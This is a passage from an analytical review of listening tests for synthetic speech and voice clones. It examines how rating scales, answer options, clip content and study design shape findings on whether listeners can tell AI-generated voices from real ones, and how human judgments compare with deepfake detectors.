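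Shen and colleagues also compared Tacotron 2 with an older synthesis system on 37 news headlines. Tacotron 2 scored 0.142 higher, give or take 0.338, and they called this a virtual tie. But the interval extends to 0.48, so the true preference could easily be larger than the one they had found between Tacotron 2 and real speech.

The claim for NaturalSpeech is better supported. Tan and colleagues did not publish a confidence interval for its comparative score, but their p-values for four older systems in the same kind of test imply standard errors of about 0.03 to 0.05. If its standard error is similar, the 90 percent interval for NaturalSpeech would lie within about 0.1 of zero and pass with a margin of 0.15. This is a rough estimate, since the p-values come from a rank-based test and the calculation treats all the ratings as independent. Excluding oddly spoken recordings moved the score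 by 0.10, so that decision mattered about as much as sampling error.

Cooper and colleagues ask reviewers to check that the listening test was rigorous enough to support a claim of equivalence, though they do not rule out such claims. They note that side-by-side comparisons and difficult sentences can reveal differences that ordinary ratings miss. Researchers can also select clips whose acoustic properties differ most between systems. A tie on such material is much better evidence of equivalence than a tie on easy sentences.

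### How the material and the other clips change a score

A mean opinion score (MOS) depends partly on the other voices in the test. Listeners tend to spread their ratings over the scale whatever range of quality they hear, so the same voice can score high among robotic voices and middling among excellent ones. For this reason, Cooper and colleagues advise against comparing MOS results from different papers. To compare two systems, a developer should include both in the same test.

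Tacotron 2, for example, scored 4.53 on sentences similar to its training data, 4.35 on another set of 100 sentences and 4.15 on the news headlines. On LJSpeech its MOS is only 3.52, according to *A Linguistically Motivated Analysis of Intonational Phrasing in Text-to-Speech Systems* (2025). The scores alone don't show how much of that drop came from the sentences and how much from the listeners and the other clips they heard.

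Comparative scores are less affected by the other clips in the test, but they depend heavily on the recording used for comparison. If the human reader sounds flat, a synthetic voice can match the recording more easily. In *MultiVox* (2025), ten expert listeners rated spoken questions that had to convey cues such as emotion. Professional actors scored 4.5 for naturalness, compared with 3.3 for ElevenLabs and 2.1 for the open-source system CosyVoice. These gaps are far larger than any in the tests of Tacotron 2 and NaturalSpeech.

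Context can also reveal a difference, since a sentence that sounds natural in isolation can still be the wrong way to answer the previous speaker. *Crossing the Uncanny Valley of Voice Interaction* reports two comparative tests that the company Sesame ran on its conversational voice model. Listeners who heard isolated clips had no clear preference between the model and real recordings, but when they also heard the surrounding conversation, they consistently preferred the real recordings.

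### Why equal ratings do not mean identical sound

Even a flawless equivalence test of ratings would show only that two voices are about equally good on average. Suppose a synthetic voice reads 100 sentences. On 50 of them it is smoother than the real speaker and scores +1, and on the other 50 it mispronounces a word and scores −1. The average score is 0, although listeners heard a difference in every sentence.

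A synthetic voice can also differ from real speech by sounding better. In *FlashLabs Chroma 1.0* (2026), listeners preferred ElevenLabs speech to the real reference recording in 46 of 50 comparisons. That is a good quality result, but anyone who labeled the better-sounding clip as the fake would have been right 92 percent of the time.

Varadhan, Thomas and colleagues (2025), in *The State Of TTS*, compared ratings with real-or-fake answers directly. They recruited 135 listeners and tested systems whose developers had claimed human-level results. These are some of their results on conversational speech by professional voice actors:

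| Voice | Quality rating (0 to 100) | Share of clips judged human |
|---|---|---|
| Real speech | 74.8 | 70.7% |
| PlayHT | 85.4 | 71.5% |
| ElevenLabs | 80.4 | 69.9% |
| XTTS | 76.6 | 41.8% |

XTTS, an open-source system, had a slightly higher quality rating than real speech, yet listeners judged it human far less often. The two commercial systems passed for human about as often as real speech did, which Varadhan and colleagues call parity. The shares judged human are uncertain by about four percentage points either way, so the true gap between ElevenLabs and real speech could be around six points. Both commercial systems' quality ratings also differed from those of real speech, by 6 and 11 points, so listeners could hear a difference even if they didn't take it as a sign of AI.

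Erscoi and Kinnunen found a wide gap between quality ratings and suspicion. On a scale from −2 to +2, participants rated fully synthetic speech 1.15 points lower in quality than real speech, but marked only 8.3 percent of the synthetic speech as suspicious. The task probably exaggerates this gap, because a participant who noticed one odd word might mark only that word. Every fully synthetic clip had some part marked by at least one participant.

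### What developers use ratings for

Ratings work well when a developer needs to know which of two versions of a product people would rather listen to, but they were never meant to test whether speech can deceive listeners. In side-by-side tests, Microsoft AI found that listeners preferred MAI-Voice-2 to its predecessor 72 percent of the time. When Tan and colleagues removed each of four components of NaturalSpeech in turn, the score fell by between 0.06 and 0.12, which suggested that all four were worth keeping. Someone who makes audiobooks or navigation voices doesn't need to fool anyone, and may be happy with a voice that sounds clearer than a real person.

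Varadhan and colleagues accept this argument. They think developers should keep using ratings to improve their systems and add a real-or-fake test when they want to claim that speech is indistinguishable from real speech. Some newer evaluations fall between ratings and real-or-fake tests. In Design Arena's *Audio Realism Bench*, native speakers hear two unlabelled clips of the same line and choose the one that sounds more human. The pool includes a real recording of every line, so the organisers can count how often listeners choose each system's clip over a real one.

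The researchers who claimed parity were also more careful in the text of their papers than in their headlines. Tan and colleagues wrote that they did not mean their system could surpass or replace humans, and Chen and colleagues limited their conclusion to the LibriSpeech and VCTK collections. But the full title of the VALL-E 2 paper calls such models "Human Parity Zero-Shot Text to Speech Synthesizers" without mentioning either collection.

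## How the design of a listening test shapes its result

Asking listeners directly whether a clip is real avoids the main weakness of quality ratings, but the result still depends on how researchers build the test. Barrington and colleagues found that people had moderate sensitivity to voice clones. Lavan and colleagues found almost none, although both teams made their clones with ElevenLabs. The researchers behind *Can You Tell It's AI?*, the small study of scam calls, reported that their listeners did worse than people who guess. The three designs differ in nearly every respect:

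| | Barrington and colleagues | Lavan and colleagues (clones) | *Can You Tell It's AI?* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listeners | 300 | 50 | 22 |
| Real speakers | 220 | 40 | 2 |
| Fake voices | Clones of the same speakers | Clones of the same speakers | 2 stock voices |
| Speech | Read sentences and free answers | Read sentences | Scam scripts |
| Hesitations | Left in | Removed | Written into every script |
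| Possible answers | Real, AI | Human, AI | Human, AI, unsure |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 0.73 | 0.10 | About 0 |

### Same speaker or real speaker

Barrington and colleagues asked 304 people to judge whether two clips came from the same person, without telling them that some of the voices might be AI-generated. When one clip was of a real speaker and the other was of that speaker's clone, the median listener answered "same person" 83.3 percent of the time. The paper's abstract gives the figure as about 80 percent.

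These listeners were judging whether two clips had the same speaker, not looking for fakes, so the share of "same person" answers doesn't measure the share of clones that fooled them. Someone who noticed that the second clip was a computer imitating the first speaker would still have had to choose between "same" and "different", and could reasonably have chosen "same".

The 80 percent figure measures how alike the clones and their originals sounded. The median was 100 percent for two real recordings of one speaker, and 11.1 percent for real recordings of two people with similar voices. The clones were therefore much closer to their originals than a similar-sounding stranger would be, but they weren't perfect copies. 58.6 percent of listeners answered "same person" for every pair of real recordings by one speaker, but only 26.6 percent did so for every pair with a clone.

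The separate real-or-AI test did measure detection. Its 300 listeners caught 60.8 percent of the clones and called 32.6 percent of the real voices fake, so:

d′ = z(60.8%) − z(32.6%) = 0.274 + 0.451 = 0.73

If the two bell curves are equally wide, this corresponds to an equal error rate of Φ(−0.36), or about 36 percent. Both figures come from group averages, so they probably slightly understate the typical listener's sensitivity.

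Some readers have confused the two tests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI, says in its key points that listeners "mistook AI-generated voices for real speakers 80% of the time". Most people would take this to mean that 80 percent of the fakes passed as human, but the miss rate was 39.2 percent. The main text of the same chapter more accurately says that people took the clones "to be the real speaker". But it also cites the study as evidence that people often do no better than chance at spotting deepfakes, although average accuracy was well above 50 percent for both real and cloned voices. The law firm Hogan Lovells repeated the key-points version in an article that calls synthetic content a direct threat to fraud controls.

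### Answer options and the level of chance

When a test has two possible answers and equal numbers of real and fake clips, guessing gives 50 percent correct overall. The share of fakes that a guesser catches depends on how often they answer "AI". In the study by Lavan and colleagues, the listeners who heard clones labeled 42 percent of them as AI, but they also labeled 38 percent of the real voices as AI. Someone who answered "AI" to a random 40 percent of the clips would have done about as well.

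Adding a third answer option changes the score expected from guessing. In *Can You Tell It's AI?*, listeners could answer "AI", "human" or "unsure", and the researchers counted "unsure" as wrong. The 22 listeners gave 132 correct answers out of 352, or 37.5 percent. The researchers compared this with 50 percent and concluded that people had done "reliably worse than random guessing".

The result should not be compared with 50 percent, because listeners could also answer "unsure." If they do so for a share u of the clips and guess on the rest, their expected accuracy is (1 − u)/2. With u at 25 percent, that is exactly 37.5 percent, so people who heard no difference between real and generated speech would, on average, have produced the published result.

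The actual share of "unsure" answers was lower. The paper doesn't give their total number, but it lists the most common answer for each clip and the share of listeners who gave it. Those shares and the 132 correct answers put the number of "unsure" answers between 41 and 70, or 12 to 20 percent. Listeners who answered "unsure" that often and guessed the rest would have scored 40 to 44 percent. The scoring rule therefore explains between half and four fifths of the gap between 37.5 and 50 percent. The remaining 3 to 7 points are too small a difference to mean much with so few listeners and voices.

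The sensitivity the researchers report also conflicts with their conclusion. In a test with two answers, people can only do reliably worse than guessing if they hear a difference and label it the wrong way round. That would make d′ clearly negative, but the researchers found it was about zero, which is what guessing produces. They also report a mild bias toward answering "human". Part of that bias may come from the "unsure" answers, which lower both the hit rate and the false alarm rate and so look like reluctance to answer "AI".

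An "unsure" option is still useful, because a person who has doubts about a call can hang up and ring back. Researchers who offer it should report the "unsure" answers separately and calculate accuracy from the definite answers. In this study, that accuracy was between 42 and 47 percent.

The level of chance is even less obvious when listeners mark suspicious passages, as they did for Erscoi and Kinnunen. Everything a participant leaves unmarked counts as "real", so someone who marks nothing gets every real passage right and every fake one wrong. Participants marked 8.3 percent of the speech in fully synthetic clips and 3.6 percent in fully real ones, so they marked fake speech at more than twice the rate of real speech. This comparison is more informative than the 8.3 percent alone, which the researchers describe as below chance. Erscoi and Kinnunen calculated a d′ of 0.43 and an equal error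 rate of 41 percent, which is poor but better than guessing.

Participants could also flag a single moment, which counted as roughly half a second of speech. Someone who was certain that a ten-second clip was fake, and flagged it once, would score about 5 percent on it.

### What the clips contain

Barrington and colleagues used clips lasting from less than a second to 52 seconds. Listeners were more accurate on longer clips and on unscripted speech, in which people answered open questions instead of reading sentences aloud. In their statistical model, the odds of a correct answer were about 36 percent higher for unscripted clips than for scripted clips of the same length, enough to raise an accuracy of 62 percent to about 69 percent.

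Unscripted answers tended to be longer, so the researchers tried to separate the effect of length from that of scripting with 25 new clips and 30 new listeners. Median accuracy was 56.7 percent for scripted clips, 76.7 percent for unscripted ones, and 83.3 percent for clips in which the speaker read a question aloud and then answered it. For a listener with no bias, these correspond to d′ values of about 0.3, 1.5 and 1.9. But length and scripting were still correlated in the new clips, and neither effect was statistically significant when the model included both.

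If unscripted speech does help, it may be because people hesitate when they think aloud. Barrington and colleagues cloned the unscripted answers by transcribing them with a speech recognition program and giving the text to ElevenLabs. Any "um" the program left out would have been missing from the clone but not from the real recording. Six recordings in the main test got a correct answer from every listener who heard them. All six were real, five were unscripted, and they contained background noise, mouth clicks and hesitations.

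The researchers who made the scam calls removed hesitation as a cue by writing "uh", "um" and repeated words into the scripts, so that the human speakers and the AI voices hesitated in the same places. Listeners often gave such imperfections as their reason for answering "human", which made the AI voices more likely to pass as human. The scripts may also have made the real recordings less convincing, since a scripted "um" can sound less natural than a real hesitation. Some listeners judged the script more than the voice. One was sure that a clip was AI-generated because banks use automated customer service.

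Even the length of these clips is uncertain. The paper describes scripts of 42 to 58 words that take 10 to 15 seconds to say, but the scripts in its appendix are about 80 to 115 words long. Those would normally take about half a minute or more to read aloud.

Lavan and colleagues went furthest in controlling what listeners heard. They chose human recordings without obvious reading mistakes, and regenerated AI clips that had audible flaws. They then used software to remove background noise, breaths, clicks and silences from all the clips. They argued that anyone who wants to deceive people would also discard bad fakes, and that cleaning only the AI clips would bias the comparison.

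Both arguments are reasonable, but the test is still unrealistic because real callers don't edit out their own breaths and hesitations, although scammers may well polish their fakes. The d′ of 0.10 therefore shows how well people distinguish good clones from human recordings after researchers have removed much of what might identify those recordings as human. Listeners might score higher on ordinary recordings.

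It is hard to say how much higher, because the sounds that listeners rely on are not always informative. Barrington and colleagues found that the average level of background noise had no significant effect on accuracy, although listeners often mentioned it. The least accurate fifth of their listeners mentioned breathing as often as inflection, while the most accurate fifth mentioned inflection most. The two studies also differed in the amount of speech used for cloning, the speakers' accents and the share of unscripted clips, so cleaning may explain only part of the gap between 0.73 and 0.10. To measure its effect, researchers would have to play listeners cleaned and uncleaned versions of the same clips.

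### The other voices in the test

Lavan and colleagues played the same 40 human recordings to three groups of fifty people. Listeners called 81 percent of the recordings human when the other clips were generic AI voices, 62 percent when they were clones, and 72 percent when the test included both. The researchers suggest that real voices sound more human next to less convincing fakes, and that people start to doubt their own judgment when the fakes are very good.

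Listeners called 58 percent of the clones human when they heard only clones and real voices, and 70 percent when the test also included less convincing generic voices. But their ability to tell clones from real voices hardly changed (d′ went from 0.10 to 0.13), because they also called real voices human more often.

(One result from the combined test looks like an error. Lavan and colleagues report a d′ of 2.93 for the generic voices, but listeners called 72 percent of the human voices and 39 percent of the generic ones human, which gives about 0.86. Averaging over listeners can't explain such a large difference. A listener with the sensitivity and bias they report would have called only about 2 percent of the generic voices human.)

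Lavan and colleagues were mainly looking for hyperrealism. Some researchers have found that people judge AI-generated faces to be human more often than photographs of real faces. If voices had the same effect, d′ would be negative, because people would hear a difference and draw the wrong conclusion from it. The team expected this with clones, but listeners called the clones human slightly less often than the real voices in both tests. In the first test, listeners also rated how real the voices sounded on a scale from 0 to 100, and the average was 56.6 for clones and 57.6 for human voices.

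Some clones sounded more real to listeners than the people they imitated, while others sounded much less real. The researchers did not formally test these differences. Each voice had only one clip, and the clone never said the same sentence as the original, so some of the differences may come from the sentences or from chance.

The listeners could still hear some difference between the clones and the human voices. Before they learned that any of the voices were AI-generated, they rated the clones as more dominant, by 49.4 to 44.0 out of 100.

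News reports dropped most of these conditions. Live Science's *AI voices are now indistinguishable from real human voices* reported that the average listener can no longer tell deepfake voices from real people. Queen Mary University of London's press release about the study, *AI-generated voices now indistinguishable from real human voices*, has an equally broad title, but its text limits the claim to clones. This matters because listeners could often tell the generic voices from real ones (d′ = 1.30). Euronews (2025) was more careful, reporting that most people recognised the generic voices as fake, and that listeners judged 58 percent of clones and 62 percent of real voices to be real.

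### Examples and warnings

Before the real-or-AI test, Barrington and colleagues played each listener two real and two AI-generated voices to show how realistic the fakes were. Listeners learn from such examples that a fake can sound good, and may also learn what this system sounds like.

Listeners can also learn about the voices during a test. In the study by Lavan and colleagues, listeners rated every clip for trustworthiness, dominance and realness before classifying it. They had already heard each clip three times by then, which makes their low sensitivity to clones more striking.

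Erscoi and Kinnunen told some participants that they were evaluating a groundbreaking communication technology, and others that a malicious actor was targeting the users of a social media platform. The researchers also labeled the clip as coming from a verified source on a random half of the trials. Neither the story nor the label reliably affected accuracy by itself. But all the participants knew they were listening for synthetic speech, which the researchers think probably weakened the effects of both.

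### Counting voices as well as listeners

The 352 answers in *Can You Tell It's AI?* are not independent, because each listener gave 16 of them. A listener who believes that only humans say "um" will make the same mistake on one AI clip after another. Individual scores ranged from 2 to 14 correct out of 16. Someone guessing at random would get 14 or more right about once in 480 attempts, so the listeners probably differed in more than luck.

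The range of scores gives a rough idea of how much this matters. If every answer were independent and had a 37.5 percent chance of being correct, the scores would have a standard deviation of √(16 × 0.375 × 0.625), or 1.9. The highest and lowest of the 22 scores were 12 apart, which suggests a standard deviation of about 3.1. Using this larger figure widens the 95 percent confidence interval for accuracy from 32 to 43 percent to about 29 to 46 percent. That interval includes the full range of 40 to 44 percent expected from guessing, so the study gives no good evidence that people do worse than guessing.

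Answers also cluster by voice. The study used four recordings from each of two human speakers and two AI voices, and one of the human speakers strongly influenced the result. More listeners answered "AI" than "human" for three of his recordings, and they split evenly on the fourth. Adding a thousand listeners would have shown very precisely how artificial he sounds, but almost nothing more about how people judge human voices in general.

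Researchers can reduce this problem by using more voices, even if each listener hears only a few of them. Barrington and colleagues divided their material into ten sets, and each listener heard 40 clips from one set. Based on the differences between listeners, the study's averages are uncertain by only about two percentage points either way, and with 220 speakers no single voice could affect them much. But every clone came from the same ElevenLabs service, so the study provides very little evidence about how results differ between synthesis systems.

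Lavan and colleagues had fewer speakers but used a statistical model that allowed for differences between clips as well as between listeners, which keeps a few odd recordings from being mistaken for a general effect. The model can't compensate for the speakers' narrow age range, which was 18 to 33. The listeners all lived in the UK, and they were more likely to call a voice human if it had a British accent than if it had an American one. The researchers think familiarity with the accent may be the reason.

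### Familiar voices

Most listening tests use strangers' voices, while many voice scams imitate someone the victim knows. Knowing the voice could help a listener detect a clone, because they can compare it with their memory of how the person sounds. It could also make a good clone more persuasive, since a listener who recognises a relative may not think about whether the voice is real.

The available evidence on how much familiarity with a voice helps listeners is indirect. Barrington and colleagues cite experiments by Groh and colleagues in which people judged real and fabricated political speeches. Listeners who had only the audio did better than chance, though not as well as people who also saw the video. Most of them knew the politicians' voices well, but the distinctive rhythm and content of political speeches may also have helped, so the experiments do not isolate the effect of familiarity.

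In other research that Lavan and colleagues summarise, people who did not know a speaker rated the cloned voice as warmer and more competent than the real one. People who knew the speaker rated a clone favourably only to the extent that it sounded like the real person. This suggests that familiar listeners notice when a clone is a poor likeness, but the ratings measured perceived character, not whether anyone recognised the voice as AI-generated.

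The University of York's *Sir Michael Caine lends his voice to AI deepfake research* (August 2026) announced a more direct test, in which researchers there and at the University of Southampton would ask members of the public to compare recordings of the actor with a licensed ElevenLabs replica. The announcement came before any results. An official replica may also be a better likeness than a scammer's clone made from a short recording.

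A celebrity's voice is familiar in a different way from a relative's or friend's. In *Synthetic celebs, fabricated family*, McVean planned to move from fakes of well-known celebrities to fakes of listeners' own relatives and friends. Tests with relatives and friends are harder to run because researchers would have to record and clone someone close to each participant, and could not play the same clips to everyone.

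## How well listeners do, and whether that is changing

People usually do better than guessing, but the margin varies widely. In *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?*, Gohsen, Libera and colleagues (2026) reviewed twelve listening studies. Accuracy was between 60 and 80 percent in five of them and between 50 and 60 percent in three more. The two lowest results, 37 and 16 percent, came from studies that offered more than two answers, so guessing would not have given 50 percent.

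These studies can't show whether people are getting worse at telling AI-generated speech from real speech, because they used different voices, questions and listeners. Repeating one test is a better way to find out. Researchers at Fraunhofer AISEC, a German security research institute, did this with an online game.

### The listening game

In each round of the game, a player hears a clip, as often as they like, and decides whether it is real or fake. The game then shows the correct answer and a detector's answer. Players can play as many rounds as they want. Müller, Pizzi and Williams (2021) reported the first results in *Human Perception of Audio Deepfakes*. Müller ran the game again in 2025 and 2026 with about ten times as many synthesis systems. The sensitivity (d′) and bias (c) in the table are calculated from the published rates, and a negative c means players leaned toward answering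 "fake".

| | First round (2021) | Second round (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Players | 472 | 1,768 |
| Judgments | 14,912 | 35,532 |
| Synthesis systems | 13 | 138 |
| Fakes called fake | 72.9% | 71.2% |
| Real clips called real | 72.7% | 64.1% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.21 | 0.92 |
| Bias (c) | 0.00 | −0.10 |
| Detector's accuracy | 95.5% | 94.5% |

In the second round, players caught 61.3 percent of the fakes from commercial services such as ElevenLabs. They caught 65.9 percent of those from systems that generate speech one unit at a time, as chatbots do with text. Older designs such as Tacotron 2 were easier, at 75.4 percent, and players caught 85.9 percent of the fakes from ASVspoof 5. The commercial figure is based on the fewest judgments, only about a thousand, calculated from the published averages.

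Müller also works for Resemble AI, which sells synthetic speech and whose voices were in the test. The finding that commercial voices are the hardest to detect is good publicity for the company. But Müller has released all the judgments, so other researchers can check the result.

According to Müller's abstract, the detector's accuracy stayed above 94.5 percent in all conditions, but 94.5 percent was its overall accuracy. On the chatbot-like systems, its accuracy was 83.7 percent. The detector is also an in-house program trained partly on private data, so outsiders can't tell how closely the test clips resembled its training clips.

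The small change from 95.5 to 94.5 percent also doesn't show that detection has kept pace with synthesis. In 2021 Müller and colleagues reported 95 percent for a detector that had learned to tell real clips from fake ones by the amount of silence in them. They then trained a more advanced detector on clips without the silence at the start and end, and it did about as well as the players.

### Suspicion and sensitivity

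Müller concludes that people hear the flaws in synthetic speech as well as they did in 2021 but increasingly distrust real speech. Müller bases this on listeners' accuracy, which fell by 8.6 percentage points on real clips but by only 1.7 points on fakes.

Distrust alone would have produced a different result. Someone who answers "fake" more often rejects more real clips but also catches more fakes. In the second round, players rejected 35.9 percent of the real clips, and z(35.9%) is −0.36. If their sensitivity had still been 1.21, the share of fakes they caught would have been:

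Φ(1.21 − 0.36) = Φ(0.85) = 80%

Players caught 71.2 percent of the fakes. This nearly unchanged accuracy suggests that they had become less able to tell these fakes from these real clips.

Lower sensitivity accounts for more than half of the apparent loss of trust in real speech, and a bias toward answering "fake" accounts for the rest. At a sensitivity of 0.92, an unbiased listener would get 67.7 percent of both real and fake clips right, about five points less than in 2021. The bias lowered accuracy on real clips by another 3.6 points and raised accuracy on fakes by 3.5 points.

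This calculation treats all players as one listener and assumes the two bell curves are equally wide. The fakes came from 138 systems of very uneven quality, so they may well have varied more than the real speech, which makes the exact split uncertain. The calculation also can't show whether the listeners or the clips changed.

### Whether the two rounds are comparable

Fraunhofer AISEC's *Human Perception of Audio Deepfakes (2026)* presents the game as a way to compare the two periods "head-to-head", because the interface and the method of choosing fakes stayed the same. But the sources of the real recordings changed. The first round used ASVspoof 2019, which draws on VCTK and its varied accents. The second used LJSpeech, which has only one speaker; ASVspoof 5; and In-the-Wild, a collection of online recordings of celebrities and politicians.

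New recordings could explain nearly the whole result, even if players had not become more suspicious. If players in both rounds needed an equally strong impression of fakeness before they answered "fake", the error rates would mean that the new real clips sounded 0.24 standard deviations more fake than the old real clips, and that the new fakes sounded 0.05 standard deviations less fake than the old fakes.

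A difference of that size between collections is plausible. In *Better Be Computer or I'm Dumb*, Warren, Tucker and colleagues (2024) gave separate groups of listeners clips from three collections and took the majority answer of three people for each clip. The majority correctly identified 97 percent of the real celebrity recordings in one collection but only 77 percent of the real LJSpeech recordings in another. That 20-point gap is more than twice the drop between the two rounds of the game, though the fakes also differed between collections, so the real recordings may not account for all of it.

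Müller gives one accuracy figure for all the real clips. The released data include the source of each clip, so anyone could calculate a separate figure for LJSpeech. A better test would be to play the 2021 recordings to new listeners.

The proportion of fakes may also have made players more suspicious. Players were right on 71.2 percent of the fakes, 64.1 percent of the real clips and 68.7 percent of all clips, which implies that about 35 percent of the clips were real, although Müller writes that each clip had a 50 percent chance of being real. Because the game revealed the answer after every round, players could have noticed that most clips were fake. With this mix, a player with a sensitivity of 0.92 would score highest with a bias of about −0.7, much stronger than the −0.10 in the results.

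Another problem is that the game plays hard fakes more often. When it picks the next fake, it gives each system a weight of 1 − a/1.03, where a is the share of that system's fakes that players have caught so far and 1.03 is the 2021 value. A system that players catch 55 percent of the time therefore comes up six times as often as one they catch 95 percent of the time. If the game contained only those two systems, accuracy on fakes would be 61 percent, although the average of the two rates is 75 percent. If players caught each system 75 percent of the time, accuracy would be 75 percent. Accuracy on fakes therefore depends on how much the systems differ as well as on how good they are, and the two rounds used different systems.

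The players also differed. In both tests they were volunteers who had found the game online, and nobody knows how many took part in both. Müller and colleagues excluded anyone who played fewer than ten rounds of the game, while Müller later set the minimum at five. The average player judged 32 clips in the first test and 20 in the second, so the later players had less practice. This can explain only part of the decline, because even players who had completed more than 15 rounds reached 71.0 percent in the second test, below the first test's average of 72.8 percent.

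Even the baseline of 72.8 percent, which comes from Müller's 2026 paper, is uncertain. In 2021, Müller and colleagues reported human accuracy of 80 percent when they compared players with the detector, and the later paper does not explain the difference.

### Other studies of listeners

If people had become more suspicious since 2021, studies from the intervening years should show it. The table compares two of these studies on the same scale, using values calculated from the published rates.

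| Study | Fakes called fake | Real clips wrongly called fake | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First round of the game (2021) | 73% | 27% | 1.2 | 0.0 |
| Mai and colleagues (2023) | 73% | 32% | 1.1 | −0.1 |
| Warren and colleagues (2024), LJSpeech voice | 62% | 23% | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Warren and colleagues, ASVspoof 2021 | 67% | 15% | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| Warren and colleagues, celebrities | 76% | 3% | 2.6 | 0.6 |
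| Second round of the game (2026) | 71% | 36% | 0.9 | −0.1 |

The 2023 listeners leaned toward "fake" about as much as the 2026 players did, but the 2024 listeners leaned toward "human", as did those Lavan and colleagues tested in 2025. These results don't fit a steady rise in suspicion. Differences in study design probably matter more. For example, Warren and colleagues avoided the word "deepfake", which they thought would bias people, and asked whether a clip was "human" or "computer generated".

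(The sensitivities for Warren and colleagues are somewhat inflated, because the majority answer of three people is more reliable than one person's answer.)

Mai and colleagues made their fakes with VITS, an older system, and imitated one voice in English and one in Mandarin. Listeners did about equally well in both languages. Other listeners heard pairs of clips, one real and one fake, and picked out the fake 85.6 percent of the time. That is higher than the roughly 78 percent expected from the sensitivity of listeners who judged one clip at a time. Listeners probably did better with pairs because both clips contained the same sentence, which makes odd intonation easier to notice. Someone who answers a suspicious call has no real recording of the same sentence to compare it with.

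More recent evidence points to lower accuracy, though again with different material. In *Human perception of audio deepfakes*, San Segundo, López-Jareño and colleagues (2025) tested 54 native speakers of Spanish or Japanese on audiobooks and interviews. The listeners were right 59.1 percent of the time and did better in their own language. According to Müller, they generally leaned toward answering "real".

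Gohsen and colleagues tested whether distraction makes people worse at recognizing cloned voices. They cloned the voices of four newsreaders and had 30 people judge whether clips were real or cloned while doing a light memory task. The task did not reduce accuracy in general, and listeners did significantly better when they watched related news footage during the clip. Thirty people are too few to rule out a modest effect, and a light memory task is less demanding than many things people do while listening.

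Pooling studies doesn't produce a reliable baseline either. *Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (Diel, Lalgi and colleagues, 2024) combined 56 papers on audio, images, text and video. Average accuracy for audio was 62.1 percent, based on only eight results, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 38.2 to 83.2 percent. That interval contains the entire intervals for images and video, so the average is weak evidence that people detect audio fakes better than other kinds, though Müller cites it for that claim. The paper's second calculation, based on odds ratios, gives an accuracy of 45 percent for audio. Because the average can be above or below chance depending on the method, it is little help in judging whether listeners have improved since.

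### How people and detectors err

Müller and colleagues found in 2021 that people and detectors had trouble with many of the same synthesis systems. Both were right on 50 to 60 percent of the fakes from Tacotron 2 and WaveNet, but on more than 95 percent of those from three weaker systems. Warren and colleagues compared answers to individual clips and found much less agreement. They trained four detectors on each collection and compared the detectors' average performance with the listeners' majority answers.

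On 1,700 real and 1,700 fake clips from ASVspoof 2021, listeners were right 76 percent of the time and the average detector 78 percent. Listeners missed twice as many fakes as the detector did, but the detector wrongly flagged almost twice as many real clips. The last two rows below, calculated from the published counts, show what would happen if a bank, for example, combined the two.

| Who decides | Miss rate | False alarm rate | d′ | c |
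|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listeners | 32.5% | 14.6% | 1.51 | 0.30 |
| Average detector | 16.2% | 28.4% | 1.56 | −0.21 |
| "Fake" if either says so | 6.2% | 36.6% | 1.88 | −0.60 |
| "Fake" only if both say so | 42.5% | 6.4% | 1.71 | 0.67 |

Listeners and detectors were almost equally sensitive, so they differed mostly in how readily they answered "fake", and moving the detector's threshold would have removed much of that difference. They also tended to be wrong about different clips. Both were wrong on 214 of the 3,400 clips, compared with about 160 if their errors had been unrelated. Combining them therefore raises sensitivity, but neither rule is good enough for a bank, because one rejects over a third of real callers and the other lets through more than 40 percent of the fakes.

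Some of the listeners' misses came from outdated ideas about what computers can do. Many told Warren and colleagues that a clip must be human because it had an accent, audible breathing or background noise, but synthetic speech can include all of these. Listeners misjudged most of the fakes they described as lifelike in this way. Detectors missed some poor-quality or robotic fakes that people recognised easily.

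Whether people or detectors do better also depends on the detector's training data. In a test by Mai and colleagues, detectors trained on the same voices and synthesis system as the test clips separated real from fake perfectly. Detectors trained on other datasets had an area under the ROC curve of 0.25, which is worse than guessing. The listeners, who had no special preparation for these voices, scored 0.74.

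Averaging many listeners' answers to each clip raised that score to about 0.95, so individual listeners evidently make many errors that others don't share. A newsroom or fact-checking group could ask several people to judge a disputed recording independently, but someone alone on the phone can't.

### Practice, training and expertise

Players of the game improved when they learned the right answers. Among those who played at least 20 rounds in 2021, accuracy rose from 67 percent in the first ten rounds to 80 percent in the next ten, and then levelled off. In the second run of the game, it rose only from 67.0 percent in the first five rounds to 71.0 percent after the fifteenth. Part of that gain may come from weaker players giving up, since only 136 of the 1,768 players reached round 50.

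The gain may also be smaller because there were more systems. With only 13, players soon hear the same flaws again and can learn to recognise them, whereas someone who plays 20 rounds with 138 systems will rarely hear the same one twice. If this explanation is right, practice mostly teaches people about particular voices and will help less against an unfamiliar one.

Neither Mai and colleagues nor Warren and colleagues found any improvement over 20 clips when listeners got no feedback. Mai and colleagues also played five labelled fakes to half of their listeners before the test, which raised the area under the ROC curve only from 0.74 to 0.76.

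Short courses have had mixed results. Sun and colleagues describe one that taught undergraduates to listen for cues such as pitch, pauses and breath. Afterward, the students answered "unsure" less often and did better on clips they had been unsure about, but part of that gain may come from guessing where they would earlier have answered "unsure". Diel and colleagues found that measures such as feedback and help from AI brought average accuracy to 65.1 percent, but that figure covers all media, and the benefit was clearest for video. *Human Performance in Deepfake Detection*, a review of 40 studies, also found mixed results.

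Training can also make people more suspicious without making them more accurate. Mai and colleagues cite an experiment with images in which seeing examples of fakes helped people catch more fakes but also led them to reject more real images. Warren and colleagues warn that a bank that trains its staff to miss fewer fakes could end up turning away genuine customers. Researchers evaluating a training course therefore need to test people on real speech as well as fakes.

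General technical knowledge helps little, if at all. Players' self-rated IT skill made no difference in 2021. In the second round, players who rated themselves highest had a median accuracy of 72 percent, against about 67 percent for everyone else. Native English speakers had a slight advantage in 2021 but no significant one in the second round. Accuracy declined with age in 2021 but showed no meaningful trend in the second round. Müller's second-round comparison covers only players aged 18 to 49, however, so it can't be used to tell whether older people are easier to fool.

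## What each ASVspoof round tested and found

Researchers rarely reuse a listening test. They have tested detectors in a regular public challenge, ASVspoof, since 2015, but the organisers change the test every round.

Besides the labelled training clips, teams get a second labelled set, the development set, for checking their work. They then score test clips without knowing the answers. The organisers also publish baselines, which are ready-made detectors for the teams to beat. The final test always includes some attacks that the training clips lack. (An attack is any method of producing speech that might pass as a real person's.)

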